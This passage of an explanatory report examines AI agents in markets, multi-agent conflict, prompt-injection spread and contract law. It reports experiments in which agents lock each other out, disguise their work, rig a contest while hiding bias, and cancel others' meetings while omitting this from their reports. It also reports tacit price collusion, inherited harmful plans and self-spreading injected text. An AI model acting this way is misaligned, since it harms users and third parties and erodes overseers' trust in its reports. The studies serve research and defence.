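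Margins did not rise at stations with no competitor nearby, though they should have if the software raised profits only by predicting demand better. Where two stations competed, margins stayed about the same when one adopted the software, but rose by more than a quarter when both did. The increase took about a year to appear, as expected if the programs, or the people who set them up, gradually learned not to undercut each other.

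This is strong evidence that pricing software can weaken competition between real firms that are not identical. It is weaker evidence of collusion, because the researchers had to infer who used the software and could not see how it worked. Faster reactions alone could raise prices. If a station knows its rival's software will match any cut within minutes, it has little reason to cut, even if neither program has learned to punish a rival.

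The economist Leon Musolff found in data from Amazon's marketplace that some sellers' programs undercut rivals during the day and then jumped back to a high price, usually at night, which encouraged the rivals to raise their prices too. People can design such a strategy in advance, so a program does not need to discover it.

Evidence on newer AI tools is less specific. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. This may not reflect collusion, because firms can also raise markups by better judging what each customer will pay. They also report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use generative AI for pricing, but the field studies of competition described here concern older software.

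The German petrol market also closely resembles the laboratory markets, since each station has a few local rivals, the product is nearly identical, and stations must report every price change to a central database. The objection therefore fails for markets like this one, but it remains reasonable where prices are secret or there are many sellers.

Agents in the flour market might be able to collude, depending on how many mills compete for each bakery and whether they can see each other's prices. If 5,000 mills all competed for the same bakeries, sustaining collusion would require a weight of at least 0.9998 on the next round's profit, slightly more than daily pricing gives them at 10% interest. Their agents also negotiate in private, so a mill could give one bakery a discount without the others noticing. But flour is expensive to transport, and a bakery may have only three mills within reach.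 If those three post their prices on a shared board, their agents would be in much the same position as the ones in Anthropic's experiment.

### The RealPage case

Sellers can also end up with coordinated prices because they all take advice from the same company. RealPage, a Texas software firm, sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters filed a series of lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers, alleging that the software had enabled landlords to collude (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A central accusation was that landlords gave RealPage private data about their rents, and that RealPage used this data in its recommendations to their competitors.

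A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements of nearly $360 million, according to a filing of 15 October 2026. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software at any time between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants also agreed to change their business practices, but they deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who was right.

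RealPage has settled a separate case with the federal government, and argues that the settlement also ends the claims that several states brought alongside the federal government. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states have asked a federal court in North Carolina to reject this argument. Landlords have also been settling with the government, including the property manager Willow Bridge (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*).

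The defendants settled, so the case does not establish that the software raised rents. The alleged route to high prices also differs from the one in the experiments. The renters accused the landlords of joining a common scheme, whereas agents that read one another's public prices have no common adviser and share no private data.

### What competition law does not reach

This difference matters because competition law mostly punishes agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. European Union law forbids anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", a somewhat wider term for knowing coordination. Firms that merely observe their rivals and charge the same price generally break neither rule. In 1993 the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

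This limit has a practical reason. A mill can hardly avoid noticing what other mills charge, and a court could not sensibly order it to ignore their prices. If the court banned high prices instead, it would have to decide what flour should cost.

As a result, the law can treat a small harm more severely than a large one. If three human managers had made the deal that Sol proposed, they would probably have broken the Sherman Act as soon as they agreed, even if one of them undercut the others that afternoon. But if three agents matched prices at $1.10 for a year without communicating, the bakeries might have no case because there was no agreement, even though they would pay the mills up to $720,000 more in total than under full competition.

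Agents that collude through private messages look more like an ordinary cartel. It is less clear how a court would treat an owner who neither asked for the agreement nor knew about it. The US Justice Department has indicated that it would not accept ignorance as an excuse. Daniel Glad, a senior official responsible for criminal enforcement, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues).

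Prosecutors usually look for evidence of intent, such as an email that proposes a price. They would find little in the instructions from Fish and colleagues' experiment. Both versions told the agent to maximise long-run profit, which is a lawful aim, and the version that led to higher prices did not mention rivals.

Some pricing programs can keep prices high without punishing price cuts, so investigators who look only for such punishment could miss them. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) covers findings that even simple pricing algorithms can make goods more expensive. Computer scientist Aaron Roth and colleagues have shown how this can happen without threats.

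Suppose there are only two mills. The first charges $1.10 about 37% of the time, and otherwise picks a price at random between about $0.97 and $1.10. It never looks at what the second mill does. With the right probabilities, the second mill earns about 7.4 cents per kilo of total demand at any price in this range. A higher price brings in more per sale but wins fewer sales. So if the second mill uses a program that learns from its own profits, the program has no reason to cut its price, and a tiny change to the first mill's probabilities can make a price just below $1.10 its best choice.

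The first mill also earns about 7.4 cents, and the bakeries pay about $1.05 on average instead of $0.90. The first mill could earn more for a while by always charging slightly less than the second, but the second mill's program would learn from its lost sales and start to undercut in return. One program sets prices without regard to its rival, and the other tries to earn as much as it can based on the results it sees. An investigator would find no plan to punish price cuts in either program.

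## What happens when agents obstruct or deceive one another?

Sellers' agents cooperate when they collude, but in other experiments agents sabotaged one another's work without being told to. Agents can also believe lies, ignore another agent that is right, or pass on hostile text that then spreads from agent to agent.

### Three agents with conflicting instructions

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite the same program on a shared computer, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. At first, no agent knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

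All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own work as another agent's. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended.

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to stop |
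| Not settled | The conflict was still going on after four hours |

Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or not at all. With Mythos 5, a much stronger model, 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Agents that reached a truce often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide.

Agents that reached a truce had sometimes behaved badly along the way. In some episodes, a Mythos agent won by force and only later undid the lockout and negotiated. In several others, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest over whose version of the program ran best. The Rust agent proposed measures that it expected to favour Rust, and reminded itself not to appear to be doing so. The losers then gave up their tasks.

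The contest stopped the sabotage, but two agents abandoned what their users had asked for, and no user had agreed to the contest. If the agents had worked for rival firms, two of the firms would have lost because of a procedure they didn't know about.

### Why agents mistake conflicting instructions for hostility

An agent can see that its work has disappeared, but it can't see the instructions that led another agent to remove it. This makes it hard to tell whether the other agent meant to sabotage the work or was just following different instructions.

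Suppose an agent starts with an 80% belief that it is alone on the computer, an 18% belief that a colleague with conflicting orders is also there, and a 2% belief that a saboteur is. A technical fault would erase its work 1% of the time, while a colleague or a saboteur would do so 90% of the time. If its work vanishes once, the agent should raise the chance of a colleague to 86% and of a saboteur to 10%.

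An agent that doesn't consider the colleague as a possible cause can only blame a fault or a saboteur. It would be 69% sure of sabotage after one loss and more than 99% sure after two. If it then retaliates, the other agents have real evidence of an attack, and their response seems to confirm its suspicion.

These probabilities are invented, but the explanation fits Anthropic's account. Anthropic attributes the worst escalation to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failing to consider the other agents' goals. The agents that reached a truce did so after recognising that the others had conflicting instructions.

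Human colleagues also get conflicting orders, but they usually know what their employer would tolerate. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't automatically know an organisation's standards of conduct and faces no real consequences for breaking them.

The same kind of escalation could be far more dangerous between states. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva imagine one state's agents attacking computer networks while another's defend them. The agents on each side might learn that more aggressive methods work better, drawing both states into escalating cyberattacks. The essay gives no example of such a conflict.

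### Why greater capability did not reliably bring restraint

Mythos 5 made many truces, but Anthropic is cautious about concluding that conflict will fade as models improve. Its most capable models were also good at locking others out, and could take forceful action sooner.

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested restraint in a wider range of models. It gave 17 models a total of 268 tasks that each needed something another task was already using. In one case, Qwen3.8-Max had to book a room for a client meeting, but the only suitable room was already booked for a regular team meeting. The agent cancelled the team meeting, took the room, and told its user only that it had booked the client meeting and sent the invitations.

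In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and the existing task failed. The agent explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and deliberately interfered in 68.5% of those. In about a third of the successful takeovers that Xie and colleagues checked, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it.

Results for two Qwen models help separate willingness to interfere from skill at it. When both ran in the same software, the small Qwen3.5-9B displaced the existing task in 41.0% of runs and the much stronger Qwen3.8-Max in 61.2%. Their rates of deliberate interference were closer, at 61.4% and 70.2%. The stronger model was somewhat more willing to interfere, but most of the gap in takeovers probably came from its greater skill at completing them. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest takeover rate, 25.2%, so capable models are not always aggressive.

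When Xie and colleagues added a sentence asking agents to avoid affecting existing work, the takeover rate fell only a little, to 38.2%. They recommend limiting what agents are able to do instead of relying on instructions. For example, an agent without permission to cancel other people's meetings can't take their rooms.

The experiment was a stress test, so it doesn't show how often this happens in offices. Every case contained a conflict, the agents could stop the other task, and nobody had to approve their actions.

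### Four scouts, one of whom lies

Agents also depend on what other agents tell them. False reviews and fake emergency alerts fooled some buyers' agents in Microsoft's simulated market, but those agents had little chance to learn whom to trust. Anthropic built a test that gave agents that chance.

A listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. Four simulated scouts each reported on part of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

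Suppose two honest scouts report that the northern road takes 30 and 32 minutes, and the liar says 60. The southern road takes 35. A listener that averages the three reports gets about 41 minutes for the northern road and wrongly goes south. A listener that notices the contradiction and drops the outlier gets 31 minutes and goes north. It can also be suspicious of that scout's later reports, including those that nobody else can confirm.

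Newer models coped better with the lying. As it became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. The liar was fairly easy to catch because it lied at the same rate throughout and had no accomplice. A real fraudster could build trust with honest reports on small orders, then lie about a large one.

### The colleague who knows something important

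Anthropic's other test of trust required agents to listen to a colleague whose information contradicted what everyone else believed. Psychologists use this "hidden profile" task to study human groups. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes the usual form, in which a group must choose the best of several options but each member has only part of the information. The group can identify the best option only if members share what they privately know.

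Suppose four agents are helping a bakery choose between two mills. All four know the same three points in favour of the first mill, and each also knows a different point in favour of the second. If all the points matter equally, each agent sees three against one and prefers the first mill. Together they have three points for the first mill and four for the second, so the second is better.

Discussion can fail to bring out what each agent knows privately, because facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up. If four agents each hold one private fact and have a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact they all share comes up 94% of the time and a given private fact 50% of the time. The chance that all four private facts come up is about 6%. An agent may also keep quiet about its private fact because everyone already seems to agree.

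In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring, investing or buying a property, with 400 episodes per model. A majority voted for the right option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models. Those models did worse than a coin flip because the shared evidence was designed to point to the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups had trouble sharing and weighing the information, not understanding it.

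*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) had already found the same weakness in groups of agents working on hidden-profile tasks. In these tasks, no member has enough information to make the right decision alone, but the group's pooled information is enough.

### Why one setting for trust cannot fix both problems

An owner can't solve these problems just by making an agent more or less trusting. An agent that always sides with the majority will ignore the lying scout but also the colleague with the deciding fact, while one that readily believes a lone dissenter will listen to both.

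Suppose an agent often hears one source disagree with three others, and the lone source is right 40% of the time. If the agent always follows the majority, it is right 60% of the time. If it follows the lone source in some cases at random, it is right less often. To do better than 60%, it needs some way to tell when the lone source is right.

An agent could better tell a liar from a well-informed colleague by asking whether the majority was in a position to know. The lying scout contradicted other scouts who had seen the same road, while the colleague in the hidden-profile task added a fact that the others had no way of knowing. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that a model can learn a distinction like this, although Anthropic did not mix liars and well-informed colleagues in one group.

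This clue fails when the only source that knows the facts has something to gain. For example, the mill's agent may report a poor harvest when the bakery's agent has nobody else to ask and the mill would profit from being believed. People handle such cases with good judgement and with institutions that agents mostly lack. Anthropic gives the example of courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness.

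### How hostile text passes from agent to agent

A lie told to one agent may do limited damage, but a prompt injection can also include an instruction to repeat the text to other agents. The next agent reads the text in a message or document and passes it on, so the injection can reach agents that never had contact with the attacker.

In *Prompt Infection*, an early demonstration using only text, Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that talked in random pairs. One agent started with the hostile text, which reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after an average of 4.7 rounds of conversation and all 50 in the largest after about 11. It spread quickly at first, then slowed as fewer unaffected agents remained.

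The text spread this way only when it also tricked the agents' memory software into ranking it as important. Otherwise the agents stopped recalling it, and it stopped spreading within a few rounds.

Lee and Tiwari also tested defences in separate simulations of office software. Labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it did little by itself, but combining the labels with a second kind of marking stopped every attack they tried. They warned that attackers who generate their text automatically might get past such defences.

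### The threshold for spread

Whether hostile text spreads widely depends on R, the average number of other agents that each affected agent affects while almost all agents are still unaffected. If R is below 1, each round of spread is smaller than the last. With an R of 0.8, for example, one affected agent leads to an average total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 affected agents, including itself. If R is above 1, the early rounds tend to grow.

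R is the number of agents that each affected agent contacts, multiplied by p, the chance that a contact succeeds. The spread grows only if R is above 1, which means each affected agent must contact more than 1/p others. If one contact in five succeeds, each affected agent must contact more than five others.

Even with R above 1, the text eventually runs out of new agents to affect. Let z be the share of a large population that it reaches in the end. If each affected agent passes the text to R others at random, an average agent receives it R × z times. The chance that a given agent never receives it is then exp(−R × z), where exp is the exponential function. This must equal the share that escapes, 1 − z, so:

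z = 1 − exp(−R × z)

For R = 1.5, the solution is z = 0.583, since exp(−1.5 × 0.583) is about 0.417, which is 1 − 0.583. For R = 2, the solution is z = 0.797, since exp(−2 × 0.797) is about 0.203, which is 1 − 0.797. Epidemiologists use the same equation for diseases, and *The impact of spatial and social structure on an SIR epidemic* derives it from a standard model in which people catch a disease once and then recover.

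Protecting some agents in advance lowers R for everyone. *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* gives 1 − 1/R as the share that must be immune to prevent an epidemic. The table applies both formulas to the 5,000 bakeries' agents.

| R | Share eventually affected | Number of agents affected | Share to protect in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Close to zero | About 5 | None |
| 1.5 | 58% | About 2,900 | One third |
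| 2 | 80% | About 4,000 | Half |

The figures for R = 1.5 and R = 2 apply only if the spread becomes established, and by chance it may die out first. Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues (2023) show in *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* that early extinction is more likely when a few individuals do most of the spreading. Most people who catch such a disease infect nobody, so a single introduction often fails to start an outbreak.

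The equation also assumes that an agent is affected at most once. *AgentWorm* (2026) uses a different model, in which owners clean their agents but the agents can catch the text again. The spread then settles at a steady level instead of ending. In the simplest version, that level is 1 − 1/R of the agents, so with an R of 2, half of them would be affected at any one time.

### How easily owners can stop the spread

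In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to persuade other agents, who then persuade more. In one setting, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then forgot the conversation except for what they had written in their files. The most successful texts affected a new agent in roughly half of all encounters. By the 1/p rule, an affected agent would need to meet only about two others for the idea to keep spreading. The researchers also found that one defence was very effective.

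A short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to the agents' instructions, almost completely stopped this. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to develop texts to overcome it, and warned agents often persuaded affected ones to remove the text. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted without a warning, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

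Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked at Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents. They found several attempts to spread such ideas, but no sign that any had been very successful. They call the threat "real but currently limited".

A month later, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reported much wider spread among agents that never communicated directly. Each worked for a different person, and hostile text passed between them only in documents their owners shared. In simulations with 30 agents, three of which received a hostile document at the start, the text reached 60% to 80% of agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna and 90% to 100% of those built on two models that were more susceptible.

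Each agent affected early on went on to affect an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others (R). If three of the 30 agents are affected from the start, the final-size equation predicts that 57% of agents would be affected at the lower value of R and 85% at the higher. The simulated spread reached somewhat more agents than this. One reason may be that documents stayed in circulation, as one document kept affecting new readers for 41 rounds. Clearing an agent's memory doesn't help for long if the agent later opens another such document.

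The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the second used agents with none of the recommended checks turned on. In a separate test, a simple filter on what agents stored in memory caught every hostile entry but also flagged four of 24 harmless ones. Strict limits on which outside services agents could contact would have blocked the version of the attack used in the main experiments. The attack also took many trial runs to develop, including more than 4,000 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

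Spread was also concentrated, with the most active fifth of affected agents causing 69% of the transmissions and about half passing the text to nobody. Checking the most widely read documents first could therefore prevent much of the harm with far less work than checking everything.

Defences also benefit agents that don't have them. If R is 1.5 and a third of the 5,000 bakeries add an effective warning, the text no longer spreads widely among the rest. But each bakery may be tempted to leave the work to others. A model's developer could avoid this problem by building the defence into the model, which would protect every copy.

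OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have reached the top of the usual tests of resistance to attack. It also found that earlier models were highly vulnerable to an automated attacker, so a good score on standard tests is limited reassurance. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* advises developers to expect others to sometimes mislead an agent, and to limit the damage it can then do. For example, a customer-service agent that can refund at most $50 per order will lose little on each order even if the customer deceives it.

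### When the harmful plan comes from another agent

Agents can also pick up harmful behaviour from one another without an outside attacker. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, gave agents either a normal task or a half-finished one in which the previous agent had chosen a harmful plan. The agents did harm in 0% to 5% of the normal tasks, depending on the model, and in 40% to 95% of the half-finished ones. They were also more likely to carry out an inherited plan than to obey a direct request for the same harmful act. Wu and colleagues wrote the plans into the tasks and did not observe a chain of agents passing them on.

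*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents passed harmful goals to their successors, and that an AI auditor cut the rate from 71% to 34%.

These results matter for testing because an agent that almost never starts anything harmful may still join in. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also describes real incidents in 2026 in which agents coordinated when they should have been working independently.

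Anderson warns that training against one of these failures may worsen another. Agents that learn to defer to a group may cooperate well on a shared project but also follow the group into something harmful. Agents that learn to stick to their own task are less likely to follow the group into harm, but they may fight when their instructions conflict, as the three programming agents did.

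## Who is bound when two AI agents make a contract?

An agent deceived by another agent may already have agreed to buy something. Under most laws on electronic commerce, the contract binds the people or firms that used the agents, even if none of them read it. The law is less clear about when they can get out of a contract that was plainly a mistake.

### What firms use today

Some firms already let software negotiate real contracts, but usually with a person on the other side. In 2021, Walmart had a chatbot made by Pactum negotiate with suppliers of equipment and services that Walmart itself uses. People at the suppliers typed their answers to the chatbot. Remko Van Hoek and colleagues reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2022 that it reached deals with 64% of the suppliers in the pilot and saved 1.5% on average.

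In November 2023, the legal software firm Luminance demonstrated two AI systems agreeing on a confidentiality contract within minutes. People only had to sign it. But Luminance had made both systems, and the other party was one of its customers.

In June 2026, two companies, ClawBank and Shodai, announced that a pair of AI agents had negotiated, signed and carried out a contract, each acting through its own registered company. According to the crypto news outlet Unchained, ClawBank's founder told the agents to "find another legal entity, and buy or sell something". They agreed on a contract for a logo, with a single milestone. The account comes from the two companies, and ClawBank seems to have supplied both agents. The parties to such a contract would be the registered companies, so the case does not show that software itself can be a party.

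Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, has built a more demanding test of 500 tasks, described in *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026). In one task, the agent receives a services contract that the other side has edited, along with earlier drafts, emails and the company's negotiating rules. It must accept the points already agreed, keep bargaining where it has authority, reject unacceptable demands and refer the rest to a person. It fails the task if it makes a single error. However, each task covers only one stage of a negotiation, and Grupen and colleagues leave bargaining against a live opponent to future work. Their announcement gives no scores.

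Fully automated contracts are routine in narrow settings. Carmakers' computers have ordered parts from suppliers' computers for decades, and trading programs trade with one another all day. The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), says in a guide to its model law that firms were using automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk deals and for deals under agreed rules, such as an online platform's. Agents that negotiate whole contracts with strangers' agents are still mostly at the demonstration stage.

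### How the law connects a deal to a person

A contract normally needs one person to make an offer and another to accept it. In US law, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) allows two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms (section 14). The drafters answer the objection that no human intended the deal by explaining that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. For example, a bakery that switches on an agent to buy flour intends to make contracts for flour.

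The Act is a model for state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that 49 of the 50 states have adopted it, and says the Act probably makes purchases by AI agents valid. Under Section 14, ordinary contract law determines the terms of the contract and any grounds for setting it aside.

The Act protects people who make mistakes when dealing with a machine, but it may not protect them when their AI agents make the mistakes. Suppose someone orders 1,000 bread rolls from a website instead of 100, and the site offers no chance to correct the order. The buyer can cancel by promptly reporting the error and returning the rolls unused. If the buyer's AI agent made the same error, this rule would not apply, because it covers only errors by individuals. The buyer would have to rely on the general law of mistake.

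UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It covers both programs that follow fixed rules and those whose output can vary, but it takes effect in a country only when that country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to take that action, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure for attributing it. A user cannot avoid responsibility just because the result was unexpected.

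Article 8, which is optional, limits this rule. The other side cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose the bakery's agent has a secret limit of $1.10 a kilo but agrees to pay $1.30. Article 8 probably would not help the bakery, because $1.30 is a plausible price and the mill had no way to know the limit. It probably would help if the agent agreed to pay $130, because the mill should have known that the bakery did not expect to pay that much.

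### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, owes them duties and can be sued. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of US law, states that a computer program cannot be an agent. The drafters' commentary on the Uniform Act likewise describes an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it.

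The difference matters when an agent ignores its instructions. Suppose a human buyer with a limit of $1.10 agrees to pay $1.30. The contract still binds the bakery if the bakery gave the mill good reason to think the person had authority, for example by making the buyer its purchasing manager. Otherwise it does not, and the mill can usually claim its losses from the buyer.

If the bakery's AI agent agrees to $1.30, the law treats the acceptance as the bakery's own act. The secret limit doesn't excuse the bakery, just as forgetting its own budget wouldn't. The bakery has no human buyer to sue, but it might have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, depending on their contract.

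Recent rulings have also held a person or firm responsible rather than the software, though not in disputes between two agents. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a passenger about a discount. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

On 4 August 2026, a US federal appeals court ruled in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon's website for its users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court lifted an order blocking the agent because the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. The case concerned anti-hacking law, and Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) warns that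 the ruling depended on how this particular tool worked and leaves room for contract claims.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

A leading case on mistakes by automated traders is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, meaning its own program constantly offered to buy and sell so that customers could always trade. The program based its offers on prices at other exchanges.

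B2C2, a trading firm, also used a program, which calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on Quoine's exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had written most of the program. He foresaw that there might sometimes be too few orders, so he gave the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether. In April 2017, the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoins.

The failure developed over six days:

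1. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing new orders for ether.
2. Customers gradually used up the existing orders, and by 19 April very few were left.
3. Quoine's software used these few orders to value the accounts of two customers who had borrowed ether. It concluded that they might be unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
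4. B2C2's program had too few orders to work with and used its fallback price. Its offers became the cheapest left on the exchange, so Quoine's software accepted them.

B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoins in 13 trades. At the market rate, the ether was worth about 12 bitcoins. One customer had supposedly paid around 3,000 bitcoins but owned only 13.5.

Early the next morning, Boonen saw the trades and sent Quoine an email with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms stated that completed orders were irreversible. A risk warning on its website said it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found that this warning was not part of the contract.

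### Whose knowledge counts?

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers had made a mistake. Singapore law can release one side from a contract if it was mistaken about the terms and the other side knew. In an earlier case, a website had accidentally priced laser printers at S$66 instead of S$3,854, and the buyers could not enforce the sale because they knew about the error. If the other side did not know about the mistake but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also acted unconscionably.

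Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over, and a program that follows fixed rules knows nothing. Four of the five judges therefore looked at what the programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the contract was formed. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of this. Someone who learned of a mistake later and deliberately left the program running could also fail this test.

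Boonen passed this test because he had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program working and protect B2C2 in extreme conditions, thought such trades unlikely, and did not know about Quoine's failure. The majority also found that the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. This was not a mistake about the contracts' terms, so it did not make the contracts void. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

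The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He concluded that any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought something had gone badly wrong, and that Boonen's email showed he had thought so too. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and using them should not commit people to obviously absurd results. He did not think Quoine's carelessness was decisive, since an accident, such as a mouse eating through a cable, could have caused the same failure.

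Under the majority's test, firms know in advance that a completed trade will normally stand, which matters if a program resells what it has bought within seconds. Mance accepted this concern but thought judges could meet it by refusing to cancel a trade when cancellation would harm an innocent later buyer. Under his test, judges would reopen only deals that everyone in the market would recognise as errors, so it would create less uncertainty than a general power to review unfair prices.

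### When an agent forms its own terms

The majority stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. Boonen had decided in advance what the program would do when there were too few orders. Someone who gives a language model a goal and a price limit has not decided what it will offer or how it will respond if the other side makes an error.

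Suppose the bakery's agent means to offer $1.00 a kilo but writes $10.00. The mill's agent notes in its log that this is probably a misplaced decimal point, then accepts. If a human sales manager had suspected the mistake and accepted anyway, the bakery could escape the contract under the rule in the printer case. But the model's developer knew nothing about flour, and the mill's manager, who wrote the agent's instructions, knew nothing about this offer. If a court looked only at what these people knew and intended, the bakery might have to pay an extra $900,000 for 100,000 kilos.

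Academic critics of the trial ruling in Quoine's case had raised a similar concern. If nobody on one side knows that a contract is being made, that side can never know about a mistake, so automation would protect it entirely from the law of mistake. The majority responded by looking at what the programmer knew, but this is less convincing when the programmer does not choose the terms.

Courts could examine the owner's instructions more closely. If the mill had told its agent to accept obvious pricing errors at once, the mill would have planned to exploit mistakes, and the majority's test could still work. But an agent told only to get the best possible price might also accept such errors, just as ordinary instructions to maximise profit led pricing agents to keep prices high.

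A court could also treat what the mill's agent wrote in its log as the mill's own knowledge, as courts often do with what an employee knows. This would work well in the case of the misplaced decimal point, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that software is only a tool. It would also give firms a reason not to keep logs, and a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable record of how it reached a decision.

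Mance's test would be easier to apply, because it does not depend on what anyone actually knew. Any reasonable flour trader would see that $10.00 was an error. The test would not help a bakery whose agent had bargained badly and agreed to $1.09. Under Article 8 of the UNCITRAL law, it also matters what the other side could reasonably be expected to know. The article does not specify whether this includes what a firm would have noticed if it had not left everything to its agent, and the outcome of a case like Quoine's could depend on that.

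In 1999, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws suggested that courts might read the definition of an electronic agent differently if programs learned to act autonomously. The trial judge in Quoine's case also expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

Deception is a little simpler. If the mill's agent falsely claims there is a shortage to get a higher price, many legal systems would let the bakery cancel the contract even if nobody at the mill knew the claim was false, because they would treat the agent's statement as the mill's. But a fraud claim usually requires someone to have been dishonest, which again raises the question of whose state of mind counts.

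### A hypothetical flaw in 5,000 contracts

The rules described so far deal with one contract at a time. The following hypothetical example shows what could happen if many contracts contained the same error.

Suppose agents built on one model draft a $100,000 yearly contract for each of the 5,000 bakeries. A mill that delivers late is supposed to pay a penalty of 1% of the contract price per day, but the agents write "per hour". Nobody notices while deliveries are on time. Then a booking service that all the mills use fails, and every delivery arrives two days late.

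Each mill owes 48% of the contract price, or $48,000, under the flawed clause, instead of the $2,000 it would owe under the intended one. The same insurer covers all the mills for late penalties and has set aside $20 million. The table compares a shared model with independent drafters that make the same error equally often.

| | Independent drafters | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of the flaw** | 2% for each contract | 2% that all 5,000 contracts have it |
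| **Average number of flawed contracts** | 100 | 100 |
| **Average total of penalties** | $14.6 million | $14.6 million |
| **Total in a very bad case** | About $16 million | $240 million |

The insurer can almost certainly pay if the drafters are independent, but if they share a model, there is a 2% chance that it runs out of money and leaves $220 million unpaid. The averages are the same in both cases, so an insurer that looked only at how often contracts contained errors would miss this risk. Correlated behaviour has the same effect on total demand.

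Courts in many countries refuse to enforce grossly disproportionate penalties, and might well strike down this one. A court can also correct a document that fails to record what both sides agreed, but here both agents had agreed to "per hour", so the mills would need other evidence, such as instructions from both owners asking for a daily penalty. Some mills could go bankrupt before a court decided.

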